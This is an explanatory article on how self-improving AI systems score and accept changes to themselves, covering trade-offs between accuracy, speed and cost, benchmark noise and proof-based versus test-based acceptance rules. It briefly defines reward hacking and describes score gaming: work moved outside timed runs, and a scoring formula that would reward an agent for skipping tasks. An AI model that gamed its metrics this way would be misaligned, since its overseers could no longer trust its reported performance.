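# Scoring changes in self-improving AI systems: accuracy, speed, resource use, and gains now versus later

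## What a self-improving system has to decide

A self-improving AI system is software that modifies its own code, tools or training, checks how the modified version performs, and continues from whichever version it keeps. The mathematician I. J. Good speculated in 1966 about machines that design more capable machines, and in the early 1980s Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO generated and tested its own problem-solving rules. EURISKO was weak at judging its own results. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) recount in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* that it depended heavily on its user to interpret the output and remove unproductive rules.

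Large language models have made it easy to propose changes to a program. A model can read the program it runs inside and keep writing plausible patches for as long as someone pays for the computing. Deciding which patches to keep has not become as easy, partly because changes rarely help on every count. For example, a patch that makes the system check its work twice will probably raise accuracy but will certainly make the system slower.

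### The loop, and what it may change

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a system that follows the basic loop closely. It runs in rounds, starting from a single coding agent, which is a language model with one tool for running shell commands and another for editing files.

1. Propose. The system picks an existing version of the agent. That version reads the logs of its own attempts at a set of programming tasks, describes one feature it lacks, and edits its own code to add it.
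2. Test. The new version attempts ten programming tasks, enough to catch a broken agent. Versions that look strong get more.
3. Accept or reject. The system discards any version that fails to compile or has lost the ability to edit code, and stores the rest.
4. Repeat, with every stored version as a possible starting point.

Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a collection of repair tasks from real Python projects. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

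Designs differ considerably in the third step. Zhang and colleagues keep weak versions as long as they work, reasoning that later changes to a mediocre agent may produce a good one. A related system, AIDE², is stricter. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), it keeps a rewrite of itself only after a held-out evaluation, a test on data or tasks that the system being changed never sees.

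Zhang and colleagues' system edited only its harness, meaning the prompts, tools and control code around a language model whose weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) stay the same. Harness edits are fast and easy to reverse, as Ren and colleagues observe, while changes to the weights are slower but make gains more durable. A system can also rewrite its training code, the scripts that produce the weights. Zhang and colleagues left that for later because training a large model takes so much computation. A system can also rewrite low-level programs, such as a chip's arithmetic routines, where a good change may affect only the running time and computing cost, not the answers. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches for better algorithms by running candidate programs and scoring them. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists it among the systems that rely on running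 code where proofs are unavailable.

When a system changes how it trains, it has to specify whether it is adopting the resulting model or the new way of training. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that lowers its learning rate (the size of the steps by which training adjusts the weights), trains for a while and gets a more accurate model. If the system adopts that model, the evidence it needs is the model's score on fresh examples. If it adopts the lower learning rate for all future training, one good model proves little, because the next run starts from different random numbers and may come out worse.

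Some systems can also modify the procedure that proposes changes. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes one such system, and its experiments include a control run with that procedure frozen. Wu and colleagues keep the evaluator, its data and the record of past tests in a protected layer that no candidate can rewrite, because their guarantees hold only if that layer does what its designers declared.

### Five versions of one agent

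The incumbent is the version currently in use. A candidate change is a modification that the system tests before deciding whether to keep it, and the system makes that decision by applying an acceptance rule to the measurements. An objective is a quantity the system should raise or lower. A coding agent might have three objectives: accuracy (the share of tasks it solves), seconds per task and dollars per task. The figures below, for an incumbent and four candidates, are invented.

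| Version | Accuracy | Seconds per task | Dollars per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 60% | 100 | 1.00 |
| A | 66% | 150 | 1.60 |
| B | 59% | 60 | 0.60 |
| C | 61% | 95 | 0.95 |
| D | 61% | 160 | 1.70 |

One version dominates another if it is no worse on every objective and better on at least one. C dominates the incumbent because it is one point more accurate, five seconds faster and five cents cheaper. C also dominates D, which is equally accurate but takes 65 seconds longer and costs 75 cents more. A dominates D too, since it is better on all three objectives. None of A, B and C dominates another. A solves the most tasks, B is the fastest and cheapest, and C is between them on every objective. These three form the Pareto front, the set of versions that no other known version dominates.

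Simple acceptance rules fail even on a table this small. Suppose the system accepts any candidate more accurate than the incumbent, and D arrives first. The system accepts D, which scores 61% against 60%. When C arrives next, the system rejects it because it only ties with D, though C takes about three fifths of the time and costs little more than half as much. Now suppose the system accepts only candidates that dominate the incumbent. It accepts C, then permanently rejects A and B because neither dominates C. Under this rule no listed measure ever gets worse, but the system can never accept a loss on one measure in exchange for a gain on another.

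Whether A is better than B depends on the use. A person waiting at a keyboard may well prefer B, but A may be worth the wait for an overnight job that repairs security flaws. A designer can set a constraint, which is a limit on one objective that a candidate must meet however well it does on the others. A maximum of 120 seconds, for example, would rule out A. Alternatively, the designer can combine the objectives into a weighted score. Either way, the designer has to supply a preference that isn't in the table.

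The figures also depend on what counts as part of the system. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, points out that measuring only the language model leaves out the work of the control program that builds prompts and checks answers. A candidate that shifts work from the model to the control program will then appear to do less work than it does. One row per version is also a simplification, because many agents score higher when they may run longer. Sunehag therefore defines dominance over the whole range of budgets. One system dominates another when it can match every level of performance the other reaches while doing no more work.

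All three columns contain proxy metrics, which are measurable quantities used in place of what someone wants. Dollars and tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) are proxies for computational work, and how closely they track it depends on the implementation. Benchmark accuracy is a proxy for usefulness on future tasks. A system is reward hacking when it raises its score without achieving what its designers meant the score to measure. Zhang and colleagues rely unusually heavily on their proxy because they assume that an agent better at programming tasks is also better at reprogramming itself. Skill at self-reprogramming is part of a version's improvement potential, or how good its descendants are likely to become. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) estimate this potential in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* from the descendants' scores.

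### Accepting by proof: the Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) proposed about the most demanding acceptance rule possible. The machine rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worth more than carrying on unchanged.

It runs two programs side by side. One does the ordinary work. The other searches for a pair of things, a piece of code that would rewrite the machine and a proof that running this code now is a good idea. The proof starts from axioms describing the hardware, the cost of every instruction, the machine's own initial program, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function. Typically utility is the expected sum of all rewards r from the present time t to the end of the machine's life T:

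u = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) ]

The machine executes the rewrite once it has proved, for some moment t₁ that it can still meet,

u(switch at t₁) > u(do not switch at t₁)

If the machine doesn't switch to a rewrite, it keeps searching, so the utility of not switching, on the right-hand side of the inequality, already includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later. A machine that has proved the inequality has therefore shown that switching now is worth more than waiting. Schmidhuber concludes that such a rewrite is globally optimal, given the utility function and provided the axioms are consistent. The same reasoning covers a rewrite's effect on all later rewrites.

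Searching for proofs uses up lifetime that the machine could have spent earning reward. Its decisions therefore account for the resources spent on proposing, testing and writing changes, as distinct from doing the ordinary work, and measure them in reward, as they do the results. Schmidhuber gives the example of an agent with an empty fridge at 8:00 in the evening and shops that close at 8:30. It has no time to plan the perfect route. A crude rewrite that gets it out of the door is better than further thought, and a proof of that should be short.

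The machine can also easily prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine it will use for a long time saves more time than the installation takes, and it can do so without computing either utility exactly. But it must ignore every improvement whose value it cannot prove, either because its axioms are too weak or because it runs out of time or storage. Schmidhuber acknowledges this and adds that people are no better off when no proof exists. However, engineers routinely adopt unproved improvements, which weakens his reply.

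### Accepting on trial: the success-story algorithm

The success-story algorithm, an earlier rule from the same laboratory, needs no proofs. It accepts every change provisionally and later undoes the ones that did not help. Schmidhuber, Jieyu Zhao and Marco Wiering describe it in *Simple principles of metalearning* (1996) and at greater length in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (1997).

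Before each change, the learner saves whatever it needs to restore the old version in a stack, with the latest entry on top. From time to time, it compares the reward per unit of time since the latest checkpoint with the rate since the checkpoint before that, or since the start if there is none. If the rate since the latest checkpoint is higher, the learner keeps the changes. Otherwise it undoes everything it changed since that checkpoint and repeats the comparison, with the previous checkpoint now counting as the latest.

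Suppose a learner has earned 100 points by hour 100, when it makes change X. By hour 200 it has 220 points. It has earned 1.2 points an hour since X, compared with 1.1 over its whole life, so it keeps X and makes change Y. By hour 300 it has 310 points, having earned 0.9 an hour since Y and 1.05 an hour since X. Because the rate since Y is lower than the rate since X, the learner undoes Y. It then checks X again and keeps it, because 1.05 is still above the lifetime rate of 1.03.

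If R(t) is the total reward up to time t, and t₁, t₂ and so on are the checkpoints still standing, each check leaves behind a chain of rising rates:

R(t)/t < [R(t) − R(t₁)]/(t − t₁) < [R(t) − R(t₂)]/(t − t₂) < …

The clock never resets, so the hours a learner spends modifying and testing itself lower its rate. The rate since X also includes everything earned after Y and any later change. A modification that yields little at once but helps produce better ones later therefore gets credit for their gains. This makes the method an early attempt to measure improvement potential.

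In one experiment, a program searched for routes through a maze to increasingly difficult goals and adjusted its own search probabilities after each success. It accumulated 996 adjustments without the success-story algorithm and kept 63 with it. The algorithm also reduced the total search effort from 1.82 million steps to 0.87 million. At one point, the program had adapted so closely to the fifth goal that the sixth became harder to find. The algorithm undid the harmful adjustments after too long without reward.

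Each verdict rests on little evidence, though, because it comes from one stretch of one learner's lifetime. If the tasks get harder just after a good change, the reward rate drops and the learner may undo the change. A run of easy tasks can likewise lead it to keep a useless one. Schmidhuber and colleagues answer that every surviving change is tested again at the next check, so none is kept permanently without further testing. Changes to coding agents are easier to judge because an engineer can reset a benchmark and give both versions the same tasks.

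If each solved task earns one point and tasks are done one after another, a reward-per-time rule ranks B first among the five versions above, with 35.4 points an hour, followed by C with 23.1, the incumbent with 21.6, A with 15.8 and D with 13.7. B is the least accurate version, and the rule doesn't count dollars. If each failed task also loses 1.5 points, A comes first with 3.6 points an hour and B falls below zero. The Gödel machine depends on its utility function in the same way. Its rule and the reward-per-time rule both determine when there is enough reason to keep a change, but someone must first decide how much a second, a dollar or a wrong answer is worth.

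### Why current systems test

According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a workable Gödel machine remained elusive until capable language-model agents arrived. The Darwin Gödel Machine then replaced the proof with a test. Zhang and colleagues explain why with an example. An extra tool for running tests may confuse a coding agent, even though it looks like an obvious gain, if the tool is tuned to one setup and the agent works with others. Whether it does depends on how the model was trained and on the tasks, and nobody has axioms from which to derive the answer. Wu and colleagues likewise argue that formal reasoning handles chance well enough but lacks a usable model of a complex learning system to reason from.

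*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that a rule based on a sound proof system never accepts a bad change but misses infinitely many good ones. A computer can list all the provable improvements but not all the true ones, because confirming that a new program beats an old one may require confirming that the old one never produces an answer. This theoretical limit matters less to the designer of a coding agent than the missing axioms, which prevent proofs of even quite ordinary improvements.

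Moser and colleagues prove that if candidates may be arbitrary programs, no automatic rule that always reaches a decision can accept every improvement and reject everything else. They construct a candidate that runs the acceptance rule on itself, then works badly if the rule accepts it and well if the rule rejects it. A time limit rules out this worst case, because the candidate cannot finish running a rule that takes longer than the limit. With a time limit and a finite list of candidates, a system can try them all and keep one that scores higher than the current version. This guarantees an improvement only in the score measured under the time limit.

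A system's timed score can differ greatly from the number of tasks it can solve given enough time. Suppose a system can solve all ten tasks in a test, but takes slightly too long on each, so it scores zero. An update makes it fast enough on one task and breaks its ability to solve another. The score rises to one, while the number of tasks it can solve falls to nine. After five such updates, the score is five, and the system can solve only five tasks. Each update counted as an improvement, and the loss occurred without any attempt to cheat. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would expose the loss.

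Wu and colleagues try to recover part of the guarantee that proof offered. Their rule accepts a candidate only with a statistical certificate that it beats the incumbent. The certificate relies on valid new observations for each candidate and a fixed allowance for error over the system's whole history. This keeps the probability that the system ever accepts a change that is no improvement below a level the designer chooses, such as 5%. The certificate covers one declared score, which has to stay the same throughout, and does not compare entire futures as Schmidhuber's theorem does. A rule that rejected every change would also meet this standard, so Wu and colleagues also measure how much real improvement the rule accepts and how much testing it takes.

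## Measuring accuracy, speed and resource use well enough to compare two versions

In the table of five versions, C dominates the incumbent only narrowly. Real figures like these come from a limited number of runs, and C might well lose on all three measures if the designer repeated the test. Before writing an acceptance rule, the designer has to choose suitable quantities to measure and find out how much they vary by chance.

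### Choosing the quantities

Accuracy in that table is a success rate. A graded score gives partial credit, such as for repairing two of three faults, so it can show progress that a pass-or-fail test misses. But someone has to decide how much credit each part earns, and a system can earn partial credit without ever finishing a task.

A success rate also doesn't show how reliable a version is. Suppose one version has a 60% chance of solving each task on any attempt, while another always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 (the share of tasks solved in one attempt) of 60%. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) recommends also reporting pass@k, which counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, which requires all k to succeed. The erratic version scores 94% on pass@3 and 22% on pass^3, while the consistent one scores 60%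 on both. A user who can check several answers and pick the best will prefer the erratic version.

The tests may be faulty. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark for agents that work in a command-line environment. Repairing the tasks raised agents' scores by up to 12 points but hardly changed the ranking of the 19 agents (a rank correlation of 0.958). This is reassuring when comparing very different agents, but two versions that differ by one patch score much closer together, so a few faulty tasks could still reverse their order.

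Speed is really several objectives. *InferenceBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents tune a server that runs a language model, measures the time to the first token, the time per output token after that, and throughput, which is the number of requests completed per second. If an answer has n tokens, the time per output token is

(time of last token − time of first token) / (n − 1)

SGLang, a program for serving language models, achieved 51 times the throughput of a simple baseline under heavy load with its default settings, but produced the first token only 1.2 times as fast on single long prompts. The best agent's servers achieved 34 times the baseline's throughput and produced the first token 3.5 times as fast. Which is faster therefore depends on whether the operator is serving a queue of requests or a single user with a long prompt.

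Averages can hide long delays. A server that answers 98 out of 100 requests in one second and takes 30 seconds on each of the other two averages about 1.6 seconds, which is better than a server that always takes two seconds. *InferenceBench* therefore also reports the 90th and 99th percentiles, the delays that only the slowest 10% and 1% of requests exceed. The true worst case is harder to estimate because it depends on a single run, and a longer test will usually find a longer delay.

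Tokens are the easiest resource to count, but a token from a large model costs more than one from a small model. Measuring cost in dollars makes the two comparable. *ParetoSaddler* (Qian, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed price list, prices new input, cached input and output tokens separately, and adds up the cost of every model call in a run. Without a fixed list, a vendor's price cut would look like an improvement in whichever version the designer tested later.

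Memory is usually a constraint, because a program that exceeds the limit crashes and one that stays below it often gains nothing from using less. Peak memory is therefore the figure to record, rather than the average. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a chip drawing 500 watts for 100 seconds uses about 14 watt-hours. The chip also draws some power while an agent waits for a test to finish, and a token count doesn't reflect that energy.

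### Runs that are cheap because they fail

Qian and colleagues point out that a harness may look inexpensive only because some of its runs end too soon. Suppose the incumbent attempts 100 tasks at a dollar each and solves 60. A candidate behaves identically on 60 of those tasks, but a bug crashes it after spending five cents on each of the other 40, including 24 that the incumbent solves. The candidate therefore spends $62 instead of $100 but solves only 36 tasks.

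The candidate costs an average of 62 cents a task, 38% less than the incumbent, though no part of it has become more efficient. If the system accepts the candidate, a later patch that removes the bug will appear to raise the cost by 61%.

Dividing the total cost by the number of solved tasks gives $1.67 for the incumbent and $1.72 for the candidate, so the saving disappears. However, a version can do very well on this ratio by giving up immediately on difficult tasks. Comparing costs only on tasks that both versions solve avoids that problem, as long as the designer also reports the success rates. In the example, the two versions cost the same on those tasks.

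Alternatively, the designer can add the cost of fixing failures to each version's total. If a person is paid $5 to finish each failed task, the incumbent costs $3.00 a task and the candidate $3.82. *InferenceBench* similarly gives a server that crashes or fails a check a speedup of 1.00, as though the operator had gone back to the baseline.

Faults in a benchmark can inflate the number of tokens attributed to failure. Buchanan and colleagues found that, on the tasks they changed, 28.8% of the tokens attributed to failed runs were used on work that the corrected benchmark verifies as solvable.

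### Fixing the budget or fixing the target

A designer can remove one objective from a comparison by holding it constant. A fixed-budget test gives both versions the same time or money and compares the quality of their results. A fixed-target test sets a required quality level and compares the time or money each version needs to reach it.

The best-known fixed-target test in AI research is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) explains that contestants use one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips and must reach a loss of 3.28 on text held back from training. The loss measures how badly the model predicts that text, and 3.28 corresponds to giving the correct next token a typical probability of about 3.8%. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted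 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, as the training time fell from 45 minutes to about 86 seconds. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) reported a record of 81.2 seconds in May 2026.

The design makes the acceptance rule simple, since the fastest valid entry wins. But contestants gain nothing from a loss below 3.28, and they benefit from moving work outside the timed run. The rules as of February 2025, reproduced in ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, exclude compilation and a warm-up phase from the timed run. One compiler setting saved about three seconds of timed training but took about 25 minutes of untimed compilation, so the compiled program would have to run about 500 times to recover the time. The organisers banned the setting after the 21st record.

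The measured time also excludes the work of finding improvements. djdumpling's team set the 81.2-second record, an improvement of 0.6 seconds, after dozens of failed experiments. METR notes that the record history omits failed attempts and the computing that AI agents used to find their four records. METR also warns that a change that helps a model of this size may not help a much larger one.

Counting training steps leaves out how long each step takes. Prime Intellect describes a track of the speedrun in which contestants try to reach the target loss in the fewest steps, with no limit on time. A method that needs 10% fewer steps wins on that track even if each step takes twice as long.

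Q Labs' NanoGPT slowrun (2026) is a fixed-budget counterpart. In one track, contestants have an hour on eight H100 chips to reach the lowest loss they can. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, an agent that runs training experiments, also works with a fixed budget. This design gives no credit for using less than the budget. The slowrun's first entry took about 47 minutes, and an entry that reached the same loss in 20 would have scored the same.

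A time budget also makes the result depend on the hardware. On a faster machine, both versions get through more training in the hour, which may favour a method that improves slowly at first. Contestants can also get around the limit, for example by shortening training and doing more computation during evaluation. *Record submissions*, the rules of another contest, limits both stages by allowing ten minutes for training and a separate ten minutes for evaluation.

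Each design tests only one point on the curve of loss against training time. Suppose one training method reaches a loss of 3.28 in 80 seconds but never gets below 3.25, while another takes 90 seconds to reach 3.28 and gets to 3.10 after three minutes. The first method does better on the speedrun's target, but the second does better with a three-minute budget. The designer would see that the curves cross only by measuring at several budgets, as Sunehag's definition of dominance requires.

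### How many tasks a small difference needs

Suppose a version solves 55% of a set of 60 tasks. Its standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the rate over an unlimited supply of similar tasks, is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.55 × 0.45/60) ≈ 0.064

or 6.4 points. About one time in three, the measured rate will be further off than that. For the difference between two versions, each tested on its own 60 tasks, the standard error is about 9 points, three times the size of a 3-point improvement.

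The usual way of planning a test is to fix two error rates. A 5% two-sided test declares a difference, in either direction, in only 5% of the cases where none exists. Power of 80% means that the test detects a real difference of the stated size four times out of five. The number of tasks for each version is then roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates. Telling 55% from 58% takes about 4,300 tasks per version. Confirming C's one-point lead over the incumbent would take about 37,500.

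These numbers assume independent samples. A paired test needs far fewer tasks. It runs both versions on the same tasks and uses only those where their results differ. Detecting a 3-point difference takes about 860 tasks if the versions disagree on 10% of them, and about 1,700 if they disagree on 20%.

For example, suppose that out of 60 tasks, a candidate solves five that the incumbent fails, and the incumbent solves two that the candidate fails. The candidate scores five percentage points higher, but this is almost no evidence that it is better, because seven tosses of a fair coin split at least as unevenly as five to two 45% of the time.

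Pairing also shows which tasks a lead comes from. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a configuration that led another by 0.054 on a family of tasks, partly because it led by 0.300 on one of them.

Scores also vary by chance because an agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. If an agent solves half of a benchmark's tasks 90% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, its success rate will average 55%, and two runs of the unmodified agent will give different results on an average of a quarter of the tasks.

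*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* measured this effect in 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks, with three models and two harnesses. The same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting at which a model always picks its most probable next token. Many papers run each task once and report improvements of two or three points, which is within this variation between runs. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), detecting a two-point gain on these 500 tasks takes about nine runs, and a one-point gain about 36.

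Cost also varies between runs of the same task. Qian and colleagues ran 20 tasks six times each, and the standard deviation within a task averaged 18.8% of the mean for quality and 25.6% for cost.

Repeated runs cannot replace a larger set of tasks for estimating how good one version is. On the hypothetical benchmark, running 60 tasks ten times each lowers the standard error from 6.4 points to 4.7, while running 600 tasks once lowers it to 2.0. Repetition helps more in a paired comparison, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks affects both versions' scores. But if the candidate improves on some kinds of task and gets worse on others, the measured difference still depends on the mix of tasks.

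Public rankings do poorly by these standards. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, and each agent attempts each task at least five times. *Terminal-Bench leaderboard rankings* finds that 24 of the 25 gaps between adjacently ranked agents are small enough to be noise.

Constraints must be measured as carefully as scores. *InferenceBench* requires a server to keep at least 95% of the baseline's accuracy on 500 questions. If the baseline answers 40% correctly, the floor is 38%, and the standard error of the server's score is 2.2 percentage points. The test will therefore often wrongly pass or fail a server whose true accuracy is close to the floor.

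### Picking the best, and using the same test again

A self-improving system tests many candidates and keeps those that score well, but high scores are partly luck. If 20 candidates all have a true success rate of 55% and the errors in their scores are independent, the highest score will on average be 1.87 standard errors too high. With 60 tasks, that is 12 percentage points, so a patch that does nothing appears to have raised the success rate from 55% to 67%.

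Giving all 20 candidates the same tasks helps somewhat, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks then affects all of them. On the imaginary benchmark above, the winner would still beat the average candidate by about 8.5 points.

An inflated score also distorts later comparisons. If the system stores 67% as the new incumbent's score, it will probably reject a later candidate whose true rate is 60%, even though that candidate would be a real improvement of five points. The remedy is to retest both the winner and the incumbent it would replace on tasks that were not used to choose the winner, and to use only the new scores. Competitions face the same problem when an entrant trains a model with many random seeds and submits the luckiest run. The speedrun's organisers therefore require enough runs to show at p < 0.01 that the average loss meets the target.

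Fresh tasks stop being fresh once the system acts on the results. Each time it keeps a version because of a score on the held-out test, a little information about that test enters the next version. *The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) showed how quickly this information accumulates.

One experiment used data with 10,000 attributes and labels set by coin toss, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training data, kept those whose correlation had the same sign in the held-out data, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the 10,000 held-out examples. The standard error was half a percentage point, so sampling error alone could not have produced that score. The score was inflated because the analyst had used the held-out data twice, first to choose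 the attributes and then to test the classifier built from them.

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is a program called Thresholdout, which the analyst uses to query the held-out data. It compares a candidate's score on the training data with its held-out score. If the two differ by less than a threshold plus random noise, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns almost nothing new about the held-out examples. Otherwise, it returns the held-out score with noise added. In the same experiment, with a threshold of four points, Thresholdout stopped the analyst from overfitting to the held-out data.

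Each large difference also uses up part of a budget. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), a companion paper, the program stops answering when the budget reaches zero. The number of permitted questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set if few of them reveal overfitting.

That guarantee needs a large held-out set. With 60 tasks, sampling error alone exceeds a four-point threshold, so false alarms would soon exhaust the budget. Designers of agents, whose test tasks are expensive, may do better with a simpler version of the idea. They can let the system develop against one set of tasks, test it rarely on a second set, and replace the second set once repeated use has made its scores unreliable. *InferenceBench* separates its data this way, using one random seed for the requests and questions available during development and another for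 the final score.

### When repeated timing gives the wrong answer

Running time can mislead even when repeated measurements agree, as they usually nearly do for the same program on the same quiet machine. In *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!*, Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009) timed a tiny program while changing only the length of an environment variable, a piece of text that the operating system passes to every program and that this one never used. The running time frequently shifted by about 33%, and once by almost 300%. The text sits in memory before the program's working data, so a longer text moves that data to addresses that the processor handles more or less efficiently.

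They then tested whether the GCC compiler's optimisation level O3 produces faster programs than level O2. For perlbench, a standard test program, they tried 33 link orders, the order in which the pieces of a program are joined together. Depending on the order, O3 appeared to run at anything from 0.92 to 1.10 times the speed of O2. For another program, lbm, changing the size of the environment moved the ratio from 0.88 to 1.09, so an engineer who tested only one setup could have reported anything from a 12% slowdown to a 9% speedup.

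Repeating the measurement doesn't remove the bias, because each setup repeats its own error, with narrow error bars. Using more programs doesn't necessarily cancel the bias either. The average speedup over all 12 of Mytkowicz and colleagues' test programs still varied by 7% between setups. They also surveyed 133 conference papers and found none that dealt with the problem adequately, even though the median speedup reported in those papers was only 10%.

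Deliberately varying the irrelevant details does help. Mytkowicz and colleagues timed perlbench in 484 combinations of link order and environment size and estimated that O3 made it 1.007 times as fast, give or take 0.003. Curtsinger and Berger (2013) automated this approach in *STABILIZER*. They found that link order alone could slow a program by as much as 57%, and they argue that a compiled program is only one sample of the possible memory layouts, however often someone runs it. Their tool moves a program's functions and working data to new random places in memory while it runs, by default every half second, so one run averages over many layouts. The median slowdown from using the tool is about 7%, and it applies to both versions.

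With this tool they compared the same two levels in a different compiler, LLVM. O3 made a statistically significant difference to nine of 18 programs, but three of the nine became slower. Over the whole set, the effect was indistinguishable from noise (p = 0.264). O3 may still have a consistent effect that 18 programs were too few to reveal.

The layout of memory matters most for candidates that change low-level code, where a gain of 2% may be worth having. For an agent that spends minutes calling a language model, the surrounding infrastructure matters more. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports a six-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the most and the least computing resources. A candidate could therefore beat an incumbent just because it ran with more resources. Zhao and colleagues avoided this kind of error by re-timing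 the speedrun's old records on the hardware they used for their agents. Terminal-Bench's maintainers set the time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0 by first running the tasks with ample time and resources, then choosing limits that left the scores unchanged.

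## Combining the objectives into one score

Even perfect measurements would leave A, B and C on the Pareto front, and a system that carries one version forward has to pick one. Its designer can add the objectives, multiply them, set limits on some of them, or rank them by importance. Each method implies an exchange rate, which is how much of one objective the system will give up for a given amount of another.

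A weighted sum has a constant exchange rate between objectives. If saving ten seconds is worth one point of accuracy, it is worth one point whether a version takes 20 seconds or 200.

If a score multiplies powers of accuracy and time, the percentage gain in accuracy needed to offset a given percentage increase in time is always the same. Suppose the score is accuracy divided by time to the power 0.1. Doubling the time then lowers the score by 6.7%, so an accuracy of 60% would have to rise to 64.3% to make up for it. Halving a 10-second wait raises the score by the same percentage as halving a 100-second wait, although it saves only a tenth as many seconds. MnasNet, a method for designing neural networks for phones, multiplies accuracy by a power of running time. The number of tasks solved per hour is also a product, but it penalizes time more heavily, since a version that takes twice as long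 must solve twice as many tasks to keep the same score.

A product also gives a score of zero to any version that fails completely on one factor. *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) uses this property in a system that evolves harnesses for writing secure code. It multiplies the two results within each run, so a run counts as a success only if the program both works and resists a known attack. This is stricter than comparing averages, because if 60% of a harness's programs work and 60% are secure, the share that are both can be anything from 20% to 60%.

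### Prices in the Self-Improving Coding Agent

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, built a system called SICA that scores itself with a weighted sum of accuracy, cost and time. Each version attempts a set of programming tasks. The version with the highest score so far then edits the agent's code to produce the next one. The score is

U = 0.5 × accuracy + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 s)

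where accuracy runs from 0 to 1 and neither of the other terms can fall below zero. The system cancels any run that reaches 300 seconds and halves its score.

Accuracy has twice the weight of cost, but how much each affects the score also depends on the caps of $10 and 300 seconds. An extra dollar per task lowers U by 0.25/10 = 0.025, as much as losing five percentage points of accuracy. An extra 60 seconds lowers it by 0.05, as much as losing ten points. The formula therefore values a solved task at $20 and treats an hour of waiting as equivalent to spending $120. With the same weights and a cap of $2 instead of $10, an extra dollar would lower U as much as losing 25 points of accuracy.

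These trade-offs apply only below the time limit. An agent that solves a task for $2 in just under 300 seconds scores 0.70. If it has written the same correct solution but is still running at 300 seconds, it scores 0.35. An agent that gives up immediately and spends nothing scores 0.50, because it gets full marks for cost and time. At the first version's average cost and time, attempting a task raises the expected score only if the chance of success is above 31%. That version solved 17% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, so the formula would have rewarded a patch that made the agent skip them, although later versions kept attempting these tasks and became better at them.

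Robeyns and colleagues ran SICA for 15 iterations, which cost about $7,000 in model usage. On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, accuracy rose from 17% to 53% in iteration 14 and was 51% in iteration 15. From the first version to the last, the average cost per task across all four benchmarks fell from $1.91 to $1.70, and the average time fell from 130 to 115 seconds. The gain in accuracy partly reflects greater speed. Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge that the five-minute limit probably held down the early scores, and that much of the initial improvement came from faster and cheaper file editing.

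The table below applies the formula to the averages they report for five of the versions. Mean accuracy covers all four benchmarks.

| Iteration | SWE-bench Verified | Mean accuracy | Dollars per task | Seconds per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 49.8% | 1.91 | 130.2 | 0.593 |
| 4 | 38% | 52.8% | 2.70 | 148.3 | 0.573 |
| 12 | 44% | 59.3% | 1.58 | 103.9 | 0.670 |
| 14 | 53% | 62.0% | 2.20 | 117.1 | 0.657 |
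| 15 | 51% | 63.3% | 1.70 | 114.5 | 0.678 |

Iteration 12 outscores iteration 14 even though its mean accuracy is nearly three points lower. Iteration 14 costs 62 cents more per task, which the formula treats as equivalent to losing 3.1 points of accuracy, and takes 13 seconds longer, which it treats as equivalent to losing 2.2. Iteration 4 scores below the first version even though its accuracy on SWE-bench Verified is more than twice as high.

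These scores are approximate because they use averages and ignore the penalty for timeouts, which the system applies to individual runs. The gap between iterations 12 and 14 is equivalent to only 2.6 points of accuracy, while the standard error on 50 SWE-bench tasks alone is about seven points, so a second run could easily reverse their order.

### A version that no weights can choose

Under SICA's formula, B scores highest of the five invented versions at 0.730, followed by C at 0.702, the incumbent at 0.692, A at 0.665 and D at 0.629. A is six points more accurate than the incumbent but scores lower because it takes 50 seconds longer and costs 60 cents more, which the formula treats as equivalent to losing 8.3 and 3 points of accuracy. If the designer changes the weights to 0.8 for accuracy and 0.1 each for time and cost, A scores highest at 0.662, ahead of C at 0.647 and B at 0.646.

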